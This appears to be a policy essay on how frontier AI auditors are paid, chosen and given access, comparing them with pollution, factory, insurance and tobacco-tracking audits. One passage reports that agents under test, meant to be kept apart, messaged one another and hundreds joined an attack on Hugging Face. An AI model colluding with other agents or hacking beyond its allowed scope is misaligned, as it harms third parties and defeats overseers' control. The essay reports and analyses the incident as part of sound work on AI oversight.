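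Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 8% fewer (about 0.6 of a violation) when the factory or an intermediary paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The factories had little chance to choose their auditors, so the 8% is mainly an effect of payment. It is much smaller than the change in Gujarat, where plants under the old rules chose and paid their auditors. The measures are too different to compare directly, but the contrast fits the idea that payment does less harm when the payer cannot pick the auditor.

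The make-up of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid for the audit. Mixed teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams with more in-house training also recorded more. A regulator that worries only about fees could miss differences of this size among auditors.

The study had no back-checks, so nobody knows which audits were right. An auditor who recorded fewer violations may have been lenient, or may have visited in a better month. Another important difference from frontier AI is that a supplier usually answers to a powerful brand that wants to know the truth, or at least to avoid a scandal. An AI developer that commissions its own audit has no such customer, although a very large corporate buyer or a government might come close.

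Because there are few developers, an auditor that loses one client can't easily find another, which makes repeat business more valuable. A shortage of auditors would have the opposite effect. If developers need more audits than specialists can carry out, a firm that Tarn dismisses for its honesty may soon find other work. That protection lasts only as long as the shortage, which people who want reliable AI audits hope to end.

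### Telling auditors apart, and leaving them

A company can shop for a lenient auditor only if some auditors are more lenient than others and it can tell which. In Gujarat, auditors differed a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, compared 17 audit firms that plants had hired for themselves. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm under-reported by 1.5 standard deviations, while the best showed no bias. The head of the state regulator said his agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad, and Duflo and colleagues presume that the plants knew too.

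Car inspections give more direct evidence about the effect of choosing an auditor. Raji and colleagues review studies in which owners who could choose their own inspector picked the more lenient ones, which led inspectors to compete by lowering their standards. Owners were also less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their car. Short and colleagues cite related work in which auditors grew more lax as they faced more competition.

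Unlike the Gujarat experiment and the factory study, these studies observe customers choosing. But a car owner learns the result in an afternoon, can drive to another station the next day, and has neighbours who know which garage passes every car. Tarn would choose from a handful of firms. Most have completed few audits of frontier developers, many of them under confidential contracts. For a first audit, Tarn may have little information beyond interviews, published evaluations and word of mouth.

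By the second audit, Tarn knows much more about the firm it hired. It has seen which gaps in the evidence the auditor accepted and which it pursued, and its staff can discuss auditors with former colleagues at other developers. In a field this small, I expect auditors to develop reputations for how strict they are within a few years. Developers may learn these reputations well before the public does, because published evaluations disclose so little about their auditors.

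Switching auditors is harder because the candidates don't all do the same work. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, leading cybersecurity firms and major audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise. But a company that needs its compute records examined could not necessarily hire a firm that specialises in biological risks.

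A new auditor must also learn how the developer trains its models, where it keeps its logs and who approves what, which takes both sides time and money. These switching costs give the current auditor some protection against dismissal, because they make a developer's threat to leave less believable. But they also give the auditor more to lose if the developer does leave, because it wants to earn back what it has already spent on learning.

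The premise that companies can switch auditors is probably the weakest of the four for frontier AI today. But a single acceptable alternative is enough to make an auditor worry about losing a developer's business, and supporters of private auditing want to create many more.

### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Critics of letting plants choose their own auditors have to explain how the honest auditors in Gujarat stayed in business if plants want lenient reports.

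Duflo and colleagues found that more accurate auditors seemed to earn more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with an extra 2,833 rupees per audit, about 12% of the average fee, and with 22% fewer costly penalties for the client. The fee difference could be chance, since there were only 17 firms to compare, but the statistical evidence for the difference in penalties was stronger. The likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired strict auditors to convince the regulator that they were clean.

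A careful AI developer might do the same. If regulators and customers know which auditors are strict, passing a hard audit gives Tarn a benefit that an easy one could not. Brundage told Kahn that large businesses may insist on audits before they buy AI models, to be sure that the models work as promised and carry no hidden risks.

But this helps least with the developers it is most important to audit, because a developer with something to hide will not pay extra for a strict auditor. In Gujarat, the rate of false compliance was 29% even though there was a market for honest audits. *The Market for Liars*, a theoretical study of bribes to financial auditors, shows how reputation can keep some auditors honest without making the whole market honest. In its model, reputable auditors refuse bribes for fear of losing their good name, while disreputable ones accept because refusing would not earn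 them one. As more auditors become honest, the extra fee that reputable auditors can charge eventually falls, which weakens their reason to refuse bribes.

Scholl doubts that AI customers will demand strict audits anyway. The buyer of a building wants strict fire rules because she would lose the building in a fire. A company that buys an AI model bears only part of the harm the model might do, and may see a light audit as a sign that the developer concentrated on useful features. This argument is more convincing for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones. A bank will care a lot about whether a model leaks its customers' data, but less about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

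Legal penalties could make up the difference if they were large and likely. Scholl cites the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who paid a fine of $745,000. A penalty of that size would have an expected cost of about $37,000 for the auditor in the toy example, compared with $5 million in fees.

An auditor who issues false passes may also be unlikely to get caught. Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only months later, while reviewing its records. If a developer can miss such events in its own logs, an auditor who deliberately overlooks them runs little immediate risk. A disaster would bring more scrutiny, but an auditor could issue many false passes before one led to a disaster.

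### The case for competing private verifiers

Some of the best-known proposals for AI oversight let developers choose and pay their overseers. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out one version in 2023. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold to account for safety. Dean Ball has argued for a related system of "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision.

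Fathom, the non-profit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs, turned Ball's version into model legislation. The legislation would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses to check AI developers against safety standards. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government would set the outcomes, IVOs would compete to verify them, and companies would opt in to gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

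Fathom argues for a market for verification because AI changes faster than regulators can respond, and most regulators lack the technical knowledge to try. Freedman and Hadfield add that most experts on frontier safety now work for the developers. A market would give these experts somewhere else to work, which is a strong point in its favor given how few specialists there are outside the companies. Insurers could also eventually use the verification results to price AI risks.

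Supporters also argue that verifiers cannot compete by being lenient, because government sets the standard, so they must compete on skill, speed and price. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares verifiers' work to crash-testing a product rather than auditing whether a company kept its word.

Gujarat shows the difficulty with this answer. The law there set exact pollution limits that auditors could not relax, but they misreported the measurements. An IVO would have more room for leniency, because it would have to judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, and no instrument measures that risk. The crash-test comparison suggests a partial remedy, which is for IVOs to rely more on tests that others can repeat, so that false results are easier to catch.

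Scholl objects that competition will push verifiers to apply the minimum rules as fast and cheaply as they can, since doing more is bad business. He also notes that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer, whereas under Fathom's plan the verifier's main sanction is to withhold certification, which means losing the client and the income.

Making the scheme voluntary adds to the problem, because a developer that dislikes every available IVO can leave. A verifier then has to worry about clients leaving the scheme as well as switching to a rival. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, roughly 30% of plants filed none in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants were among them. The legal benefits of opting in would have to be large to attract the developers that most need checking.

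### Can the threat of losing a licence fix it?

The natural reply to Scholl is that government can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. This threat is more powerful than a fine because it also puts the verifier's other clients at risk. Suppose the auditor in the toy example has five other clients, each worth $1 million a year for five years. If exposure means losing all $25 million as well as paying the $20 million fine, the expected cost of a false pass rises from $1 million to $2.25 million. That is still less than the $5 million the auditor gains, but the chance of exposure needed to make a false pass unprofitable falls from 25% to about 11%.

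So a licence can do a lot of good if somebody catches false passes reasonably often and the government is then willing to act. There is reason to doubt both conditions. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems and found accreditation in every third-party system where the company picked and paid the auditor, so accreditation can't be what separates the good ones from the bad. Rating agencies also had official approval before 2008, and Scholl argues that their penalties came many years late and were never big enough to threaten their survival.

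He also points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms, for fear of leaving too few. That fear would be stronger in AI. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's new pilot scheme allows at most five IVOs. If the state withdrew one licence, the others would have to take on its clients, perhaps in the middle of an audit and with no spare specialists. An IVO that knows this has less reason to fear losing its licence, especially if it is the largest.

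Smaller penalties would be easier to impose. Partnership on AI recommends that the bodies overseeing AI auditors keep public registers of members, hear complaints and whistleblowers' reports, arrange peer review and publish disciplinary outcomes. A regulator could suspend the person who signed a false report and leave the firm open, so the market would lose one auditor instead of fifty. Publishing disciplinary outcomes would also make reputation more effective by helping customers learn which auditors are strict.

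Scholl considers assigning verifiers to companies at random, as people have proposed for rating agencies, but says it would destroy the competition meant to drive progress in safety testing. He is right that a firm with guaranteed work has less reason to invent better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to keep some competition under random assignment. Its auditors could not compete for a plant's favour, but in the second year they could earn 50% more by being among the most accurate, and more firms wanted to take part than the researchers needed. AI verifiers could likewise compete on accuracy for bonuses or a larger share of future assignments, if someone repeated enough of their work to know who had been accurate.

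## Who pays the auditor, and who grants access

An auditor's independence depends less on who funds the audit than on who can withhold payment. A developer can pay for an audit without choosing who carries it out. The tobacco smuggling treaty lets governments charge cigarette makers for checks that the makers are not allowed to perform themselves, and in the Gujarat experiment a central pool paid the auditors.

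Money could reach an AI auditor through six main channels:

| Channel | Who bears the cost | Who can cut an auditor off | What they can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer | The developer | The findings and the scope of the audit |
| Levy | Developers | The regulator that collects it | Findings that embarrass the regulator |
| Pooled fund | Developers, perhaps with governments and donors | The fund's managers | Which auditors get work, and which methods they use |
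| Philanthropic grants | Donors | Donors | Which risks auditors study |
| Public budget | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators | Priorities, and findings that embarrass the government |
| Insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer | How much attention goes to losses the insurer would not have to pay |

When Tarn pays the auditor directly, it can limit scrutiny by buying a smaller audit instead of threatening to dismiss the auditor. If the contract covers three weeks of tests on the flagship model, the auditor isn't paid to examine anything else.

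With a levy, Tarn owes the regulator the same amount whatever the auditor finds. Tarn can lobby for a lower levy, but that would hurt every auditor, not just a strict one. The regulator, rather than Tarn, decides whether to rehire the auditor, and it may not want to if the auditor's findings show that officials missed something.

Basing the levy on compute would charge developers most for the biggest training runs, but it would also give Tarn a new reason to under-report its compute, which auditors already find hard to check. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster insurance programme in which developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms.

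### A common fund

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, so that AI companies no longer pay them directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, Jefferson Public Radio reports. In an outline of its policy framework, Anthropic says developers should "engage independent evaluators", which seems to leave the hiring to developers. So it is unclear how much control over the choice of evaluator Anthropic would give up.

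*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a more detailed design. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund, or roughly $10–50 million at the spending levels of the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate after working with one company for a set period.

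The fund looks large enough. Six companies would contribute a total of $60–300 million a year, and a field of 300 people would cost about $140 million at AVERI's rates. The fund would also grow with the industry's spending, which grants may not do.

The plan's weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. Suppose Tarn supplies $50 million of a $150 million fund, and one of the fund's auditors has just criticised it. Tarn can't dismiss the auditor, but it can mention to the fund's managers that it is reconsidering its membership. The managers could then lose a third of their budget, and an easy way to protect it is to send Tarn a more lenient auditor next year. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but it is hard to sanction a company that is free to leave.

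They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money. That would get the fund going quickly, but it would give developers influence over the rules when the rules are easiest to shape. If the law required developers to contribute, they could no longer threaten to leave. The fund would then be much like a levy, except that a non-profit, rather than a regulator, would spend the money.

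### Donors and governments

METR, which tests whether developers could lose control of their models, gets most of its money from donations. On its website, it lists supporters including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. No developer can therefore put METR out of business by cancelling a contract. Epoch AI, another independent research group, also relies mostly on grants and donations but takes some money from large AI companies, including Google.

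METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that a frontier company's employee makes or directs, according to its *Why donate?* page. This rule is stricter than AVERI's, which allows donations from non-executive employees.

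The rule does not obviously cover a donor who owns shares in a developer but works elsewhere. Kevin Bass, a Substack author, alleged in a widely read post that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic bodies that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has written that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. METR's list of supporters includes neither body, but the list is incomplete. An evaluator could address such concerns by asking large donors to disclose their holdings in AI companies.

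Even donors without such ties influence what an evaluator does. A donor who gives because she fears that humans will lose control of AI has little reason to pay for an audit of chip inventories. A foundation can also change its priorities for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain the whole field.

Governments could instead pay private evaluators or do the tests themselves. Fathom argues in the Washington Examiner that funding CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would not be enough because adequate tests do not exist yet and somebody must invent them quickly. That is a good reason to spread research money across several groups, but a weak reason to have developers distribute it.

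### Putting an insurer's money at risk

The AI Frontiers essay that criticises developers for hiring their own auditors proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, covering harm their models might cause. The insurer would assess each developer before setting a premium, and would have to pay any claims resulting from a serious fault it missed.

Tarn could still look for an insurer that asked few questions and charged little. But an insurer that covers a dangerous developer on easy terms risks its own money. The auditor in the earlier toy example could keep $5 million in fees by passing a faulty model. If the fault had a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion claim, an insurer that covered the model would have an expected loss of $50 million. Leniency is therefore a bad way to win business for an insurer that expects to still be operating when the claims arrive.

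An insurer may also invest in safety that no single customer would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner doesn't consider the neighbours' benefit, but an insurer that covers most of the street does. Similarly, an insurer of several developers might pay for research into a fault that all their models share.

Insurers themselves have been less enthusiastic. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, Tech Policy Press reports, citing the Financial Times. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank. CSIS adds that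 cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security. Insurers priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. This is the best evidence against the idea that having money at stake automatically makes insurers inspect carefully, because they can also protect themselves with exclusions and high premiums.

Freedman and Hadfield argued in Fortune (2026) that a market for frontier AI insurance is difficult today because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. Mandatory insurance would therefore still require evaluators, but it would change who hires them.

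The harder problem is a loss too large for any insurer to pay. Suppose Tarn's policy covers up to $1 billion per event, and that Tarn faces two risks, again with invented figures:

| Event | Chance per year | Total harm | Expected harm per year | Insurer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 2% | $500 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 million |

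The catastrophe accounts for 99% of the expected harm but only about 9% of what the insurer expects to pay. An assessment that led Tarn to halve the risk of catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to the public and $500,000 a year to the insurer. It would therefore make sense for the insurer to spend most of its effort on ordinary accidents. Raising the limit to $100 billion would help, but the insurer would still bear only a tenth of the expected harm from a catastrophe, few companies could pay such a claim, and nobody would survive to file one if the catastrophe were bad enough.

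AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as a way to raise more money to cover losses from an AI disaster. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors' money goes toward the losses. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. But investors would want someone to estimate how likely the disaster is, and if the developer hired that person, the estimate would be subject to the same conflict of interest as a credit rating paid for by the issuer.

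Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. They might then insure one another through a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms do, and each would have a reason to monitor the rest. Tarn's rivals would probably want a strict assessor for Tarn, but Tarn would be reluctant to open its records to someone who works for them. The members' combined wealth would still limit what the insurer could pay, and a disaster that ruined one AI company might well hurt the others at the same time.

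Trout would have the government cover the risk and charge developers a fee. A state can pay for much larger losses than a private insurer can. But part of the appeal of private insurance is that insurers risk their own money, and the officials who set the fee would be risking taxpayers' money.

The history of insurance suggests that it works best when accidents are frequent enough for inspectors to learn from and the damage is usually small enough to pay for, as they were with steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection companies. Many AI accidents may meet the same conditions, and insurers could be good at reducing them. For catastrophes, a government would need some other reason to trust the assessor.

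### Access as a second currency

Whoever pays the auditor, Tarn still controls access to its models, its records and its staff's time. Evaluators need all three, and Tarn can give more to the ones it likes. Tarn can therefore use access to reward evaluators, as it could use fees, and an evaluator that refuses all fees can still depend on Tarn for access.

METR is the best-documented case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack.

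METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. That is about the price of a first-level audit. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and excluded its own inquiry and planned fixes from the scope. It could also redact non-public information from the published version. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others.

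METR also describes a non-financial pressure. It knew that a damaging investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and it says this affected its judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Even an evaluator with no interest in its own survival could feel this pressure, because it would want the public to learn about future incidents too. Rules about fees, shares and cooling-off periods wouldn't remove the pressure.

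The same issue came up earlier in 2026, when METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without readers ever knowing. METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced this design and made METR slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

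METR deserves credit for publishing this. The admissions are fairly strong evidence, because an evaluator has little to gain by exaggerating its dependence. They support what evaluators told Bauer-Kahan about wanting companies to let them back in. Outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is, because they cannot read what METR left out. Good relations also had benefits. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts.

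On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers were working in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei had proposed this in September. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on AI risk. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove material in certain permitted categories. If it does, METR can describe the removal in general terms and say whether it was justified.

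UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, of which the METR team has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish freely. If Anthropic also decides who moves up, evaluators at the lowest level have an obvious reason to please the company.

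Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but a bank cannot remove its inspectors. Gyges is right that Anthropic can legally revoke METR's authority. In practice, expelling six researchers whom it had welcomed so publicly would embarrass Anthropic, and METR could publicize the expulsion. A quieter response, such as slower answers and fewer invitations to meetings, would be harder to expose.

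### Equal access and editorial control

In autumn 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging leading AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The letter also suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as the companies' own safety staff. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

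Giving several evaluators equal access would weaken a developer's hold over each of them. If one evaluator left out an awkward finding, another with the same records could publish it, and the omission would damage the first one's reputation. Equal access would also prevent Tarn from rewarding a friendly evaluator with better data. Siegel-Singh makes the related suggestion that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work.

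By this standard, OpenAI's redaction powers over the Hugging Face investigation fell well short of full editorial control. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer, but METR was the only evaluator at the top level when the agreement began, so access is not yet equal. Every additional team given equal access could leak secrets and would take up employees' time, and a field of a few hundred specialists cannot staff many teams at every developer. Two or three groups at each company might provide most of the benefit.

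### What employees may tell an evaluator

Access to staff depends on what employees think they are allowed to say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company gave him one reason for firing him, which was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.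 Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in the open letter they published afterwards. In the same statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once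 and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and privacy law may limit what it can say about them. But the effect on audits may not depend much on which account is right. Engineers at OpenAI now know that the main contact for an outside investigation lost his job and says he never learned what he had done wrong. The next time an evaluator asks them about something awkward, they may well check with a lawyer first or say nothing.

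The dismissed employees asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they also asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Written rules would take little effort and would help whether the employees' or the company's account is right, because honest employees would know the limits and the company could point to the rule that somebody broke. But if the rules required a manager's approval for every conversation, the developer would control what the evaluator hears.

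### Access that a developer cannot withdraw

Some of these problems would be smaller if the law guaranteed access. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the Hugging Face incident. No government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. The experts want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside groups such as METR.

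Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors may struggle to win support for deeper changes. This is a reason to use legal powers to guarantee minimum access, such as to logs, incident records and interviews without a manager in the room, while leaving room for cooperation beyond it. OpenAI gave METR a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps in the first set. A legal order drafted before anyone knew about the gaps might have produced only the files it listed.

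## The tobacco treaty's ban on delegating checks to the industry

A legal right of access stops a company from withholding evidence, but the company may still choose who stores the evidence and who checks it. The international treaty on tobacco smuggling, WHO's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2013), requires governments to track cigarettes through the supply chain and forbids them to delegate this to the tobacco industry. It took effect in 2018, and the EU and 19 of its member states have joined. Yet the EU's tracking system lets cigarette makers choose which firms store their data and propose who audits those firms. Public health researchers think this probably breaks the treaty, while the European Commission thinks the EU has met its obligations.

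### What Article 8 requires

Under Article 8, every pack must carry a unique code that leads to a record of where and when a factory made it, on which machine, who first bought it and the route it was meant to take. Customs officers who find a lorry full of untaxed cigarettes should then be able to read the codes and work out where the packs left the legal supply chain. Four clauses settle who does what (a "Party" is a state, or a body such as the EU, that has joined the treaty):

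- Under Article 8.2, each party sets up a tracking system "controlled by the Party".
- Under Article 8.12, the party's obligations "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry".
- Under Article 8.13, authorities that take part in tracking may deal with the industry, and with those who represent its interests, only as far as strictly necessary.
- Under Article 8.14, a party may make the industry bear any of the costs of the party's obligations.

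Under these clauses, a government can charge a tobacco company such as Philip Morris the full cost of tracking its cigarettes, but it can't let the company run the tracking system, even for free.

The ban, in Article 8.12, covers only a party's own obligations. The Protocol defines tracking as monitoring by authorities "or any other person acting on their behalf", so a government may hire contractors. Manufacturers may record their own production data, and Article 9 requires governments to make them keep their own transaction records for at least four years. Article 8 never mentions storage firms or auditors, and much of the later dispute is about whether choosing them is the government's job.

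### The reasons for the rule

A cigarette maker gets paid when it sells to a distributor, whether or not anyone later pays tax on the pack. Untaxed cigarettes are cheaper, so people smoke more of them. A maker can therefore profit by selling distributors more than they can sell legally and not asking where the rest goes. A good tracking system would expose this and could lead to tax bills and lawsuits.

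The companies had also engaged in illicit trade, directly and indirectly, for decades, according to *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry’s behaviour*. Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell (2018), in *Tobacco industry’s elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system*, found growing evidence that the industry was still involved, and that its cigarettes made up around two-thirds of the illicit market. The two-thirds figure is weak evidence that the companies were complicit, because criminals can smuggle genuine cigarettes without the maker's help. Internal documents are stronger evidence. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* cites records that whistle-blowers at Japan Tobacco International gave to journalists, which indicated that the company had stayed involved in illicit trade after reaching an anti-smuggling agreement with the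 EU.

The illicit trade has changed since governments wrote the Protocol. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) reported illegal factories in almost every member state and a gradual fall in seizures of genuine cigarettes relative to counterfeits. Smuggling that involves the big manufacturers may therefore matter less now. But the rule was also a response to the companies' attempt to supply the tracking system themselves.

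That system was Codentify, which printed a code on each pack at the factory. Philip Morris International patented it in the mid-2000s and in 2010 licensed it for free to its three main rivals, British American Tobacco (BAT), Japan Tobacco International and Imperial. The four companies then promoted it to governments together. In 2014 a BAT manager defended this in Lincoln Daily News by warning that outside vendors were pushing unproven products on governments. Critics replied that Codentify concentrated on production and neither stored codes nor tracked them, which would make it poorly suited to tracing packs.

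The companies often promoted Codentify through other bodies. All four registered the Digital Coding and Tracking Association in 2011, and it often lobbied for Codentify without mentioning its ties to them. In 2016 Philip Morris sold the system to a technology company, Inexto, whose managing director had helped create Codentify while working at Philip Morris. Philip Morris and Inexto both said publicly that Inexto was independent.

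In *Tracking and tracing the tobacco industry*, Gallagher, Gilmore and Eads analysed leaked minutes from October and November 2017 that suggest otherwise. Seventeen months after the sale, senior managers from the four tobacco companies were still meeting Inexto every month in an "Operational Management Committee". The October minutes record a call for more clarity on how Inexto would achieve "revenue independence". Less than a month earlier, the Commission had published its draft independence test, with its limits on tobacco income.

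Part of this has an innocent explanation, since a newly sold business often depends on its old owner for a while, and the minutes describe a plan for a more arm's-length relationship. Gallagher and colleagues say they don't know whether Inexto later became independent. But the companies had already told governments that Inexto was independent, and it was meanwhile meeting or planning to meet state printers and mints, several of which later issued the EU's codes.

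Inexto also drafted a proposal to base the codes on a standard under which brand owners generate their own. Three of the four tobacco companies had endorsed that standard in a 2015 consultation. A manufacturer that generates its own codes could more easily put one code on two packs. In November 2017 the Commission rejected the idea because it would not have kept the system fully independent of the industry.

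Officials could not easily tell whose views they were hearing in an EU consultation on tracking. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco industry influence over EU Track and Trace (T&T) consultation process* reports that two-thirds of the respondents whom a University of Bath researcher could identify had financial links to the industry, and that their positions resembled those of the big manufacturers. Technology suppliers have customers, so a financial link isn't proof of bad faith. But a regulator that counted responses would have mistaken the industry's position for broad agreement.

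### How the EU system works

The European Union's *Directive 2014/40/EU* (2014) set out the basic structure before the Protocol took effect, and the Commission's regulations filled in the details. The system started with cigarettes and rolling tobacco in 2019 and has covered all tobacco products since 2024. A pack's history reaches the authorities in this way:

1. The member state appoints a firm to issue codes, and the manufacturer puts them on its packs.
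2. The manufacturer signs a contract with an outside firm to store its data in a "primary repository". The Commission must approve both the firm and the contract.
3. The manufacturer reports production and shipments to this repository, which instantly forwards everything to a single "secondary repository" that holds a copy of all manufacturers' data.
4. Wholesalers and carriers scan the packs, or the sealed cartons and pallets that contain them, with equipment that manufacturers have to provide. These reports go to a router that the secondary repository's operator runs. The router sends them to the right primary repository and a copy goes to the secondary one.
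5. Officials search the secondary repository. They can also set alerts for events such as somebody trying to register the same code twice.

*How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look* explains that the records trace a pack to the shop it is delivered to, but not to the smoker who buys it. By February 2023, the system held data on 112 billion codes.

An outside auditor monitors each storage firm and reports every year to the Commission and the national authorities. The manufacturer proposes and pays the auditor, subject to the Commission's approval. The report must cover in particular any irregularities in access to the data, so the manufacturer pays the auditor who would have to report the manufacturer's own improper access.

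| Role | Who picks the firm | What the Commission can do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary repository | The manufacturer | Approve, reject, revoke approval | The manufacturer |
| Auditor | The manufacturer | Approve or reject | The manufacturer |
| Secondary repository | The Commission, from among the primary providers | Appoint and supervise | Manufacturers, through the primary providers' charges |

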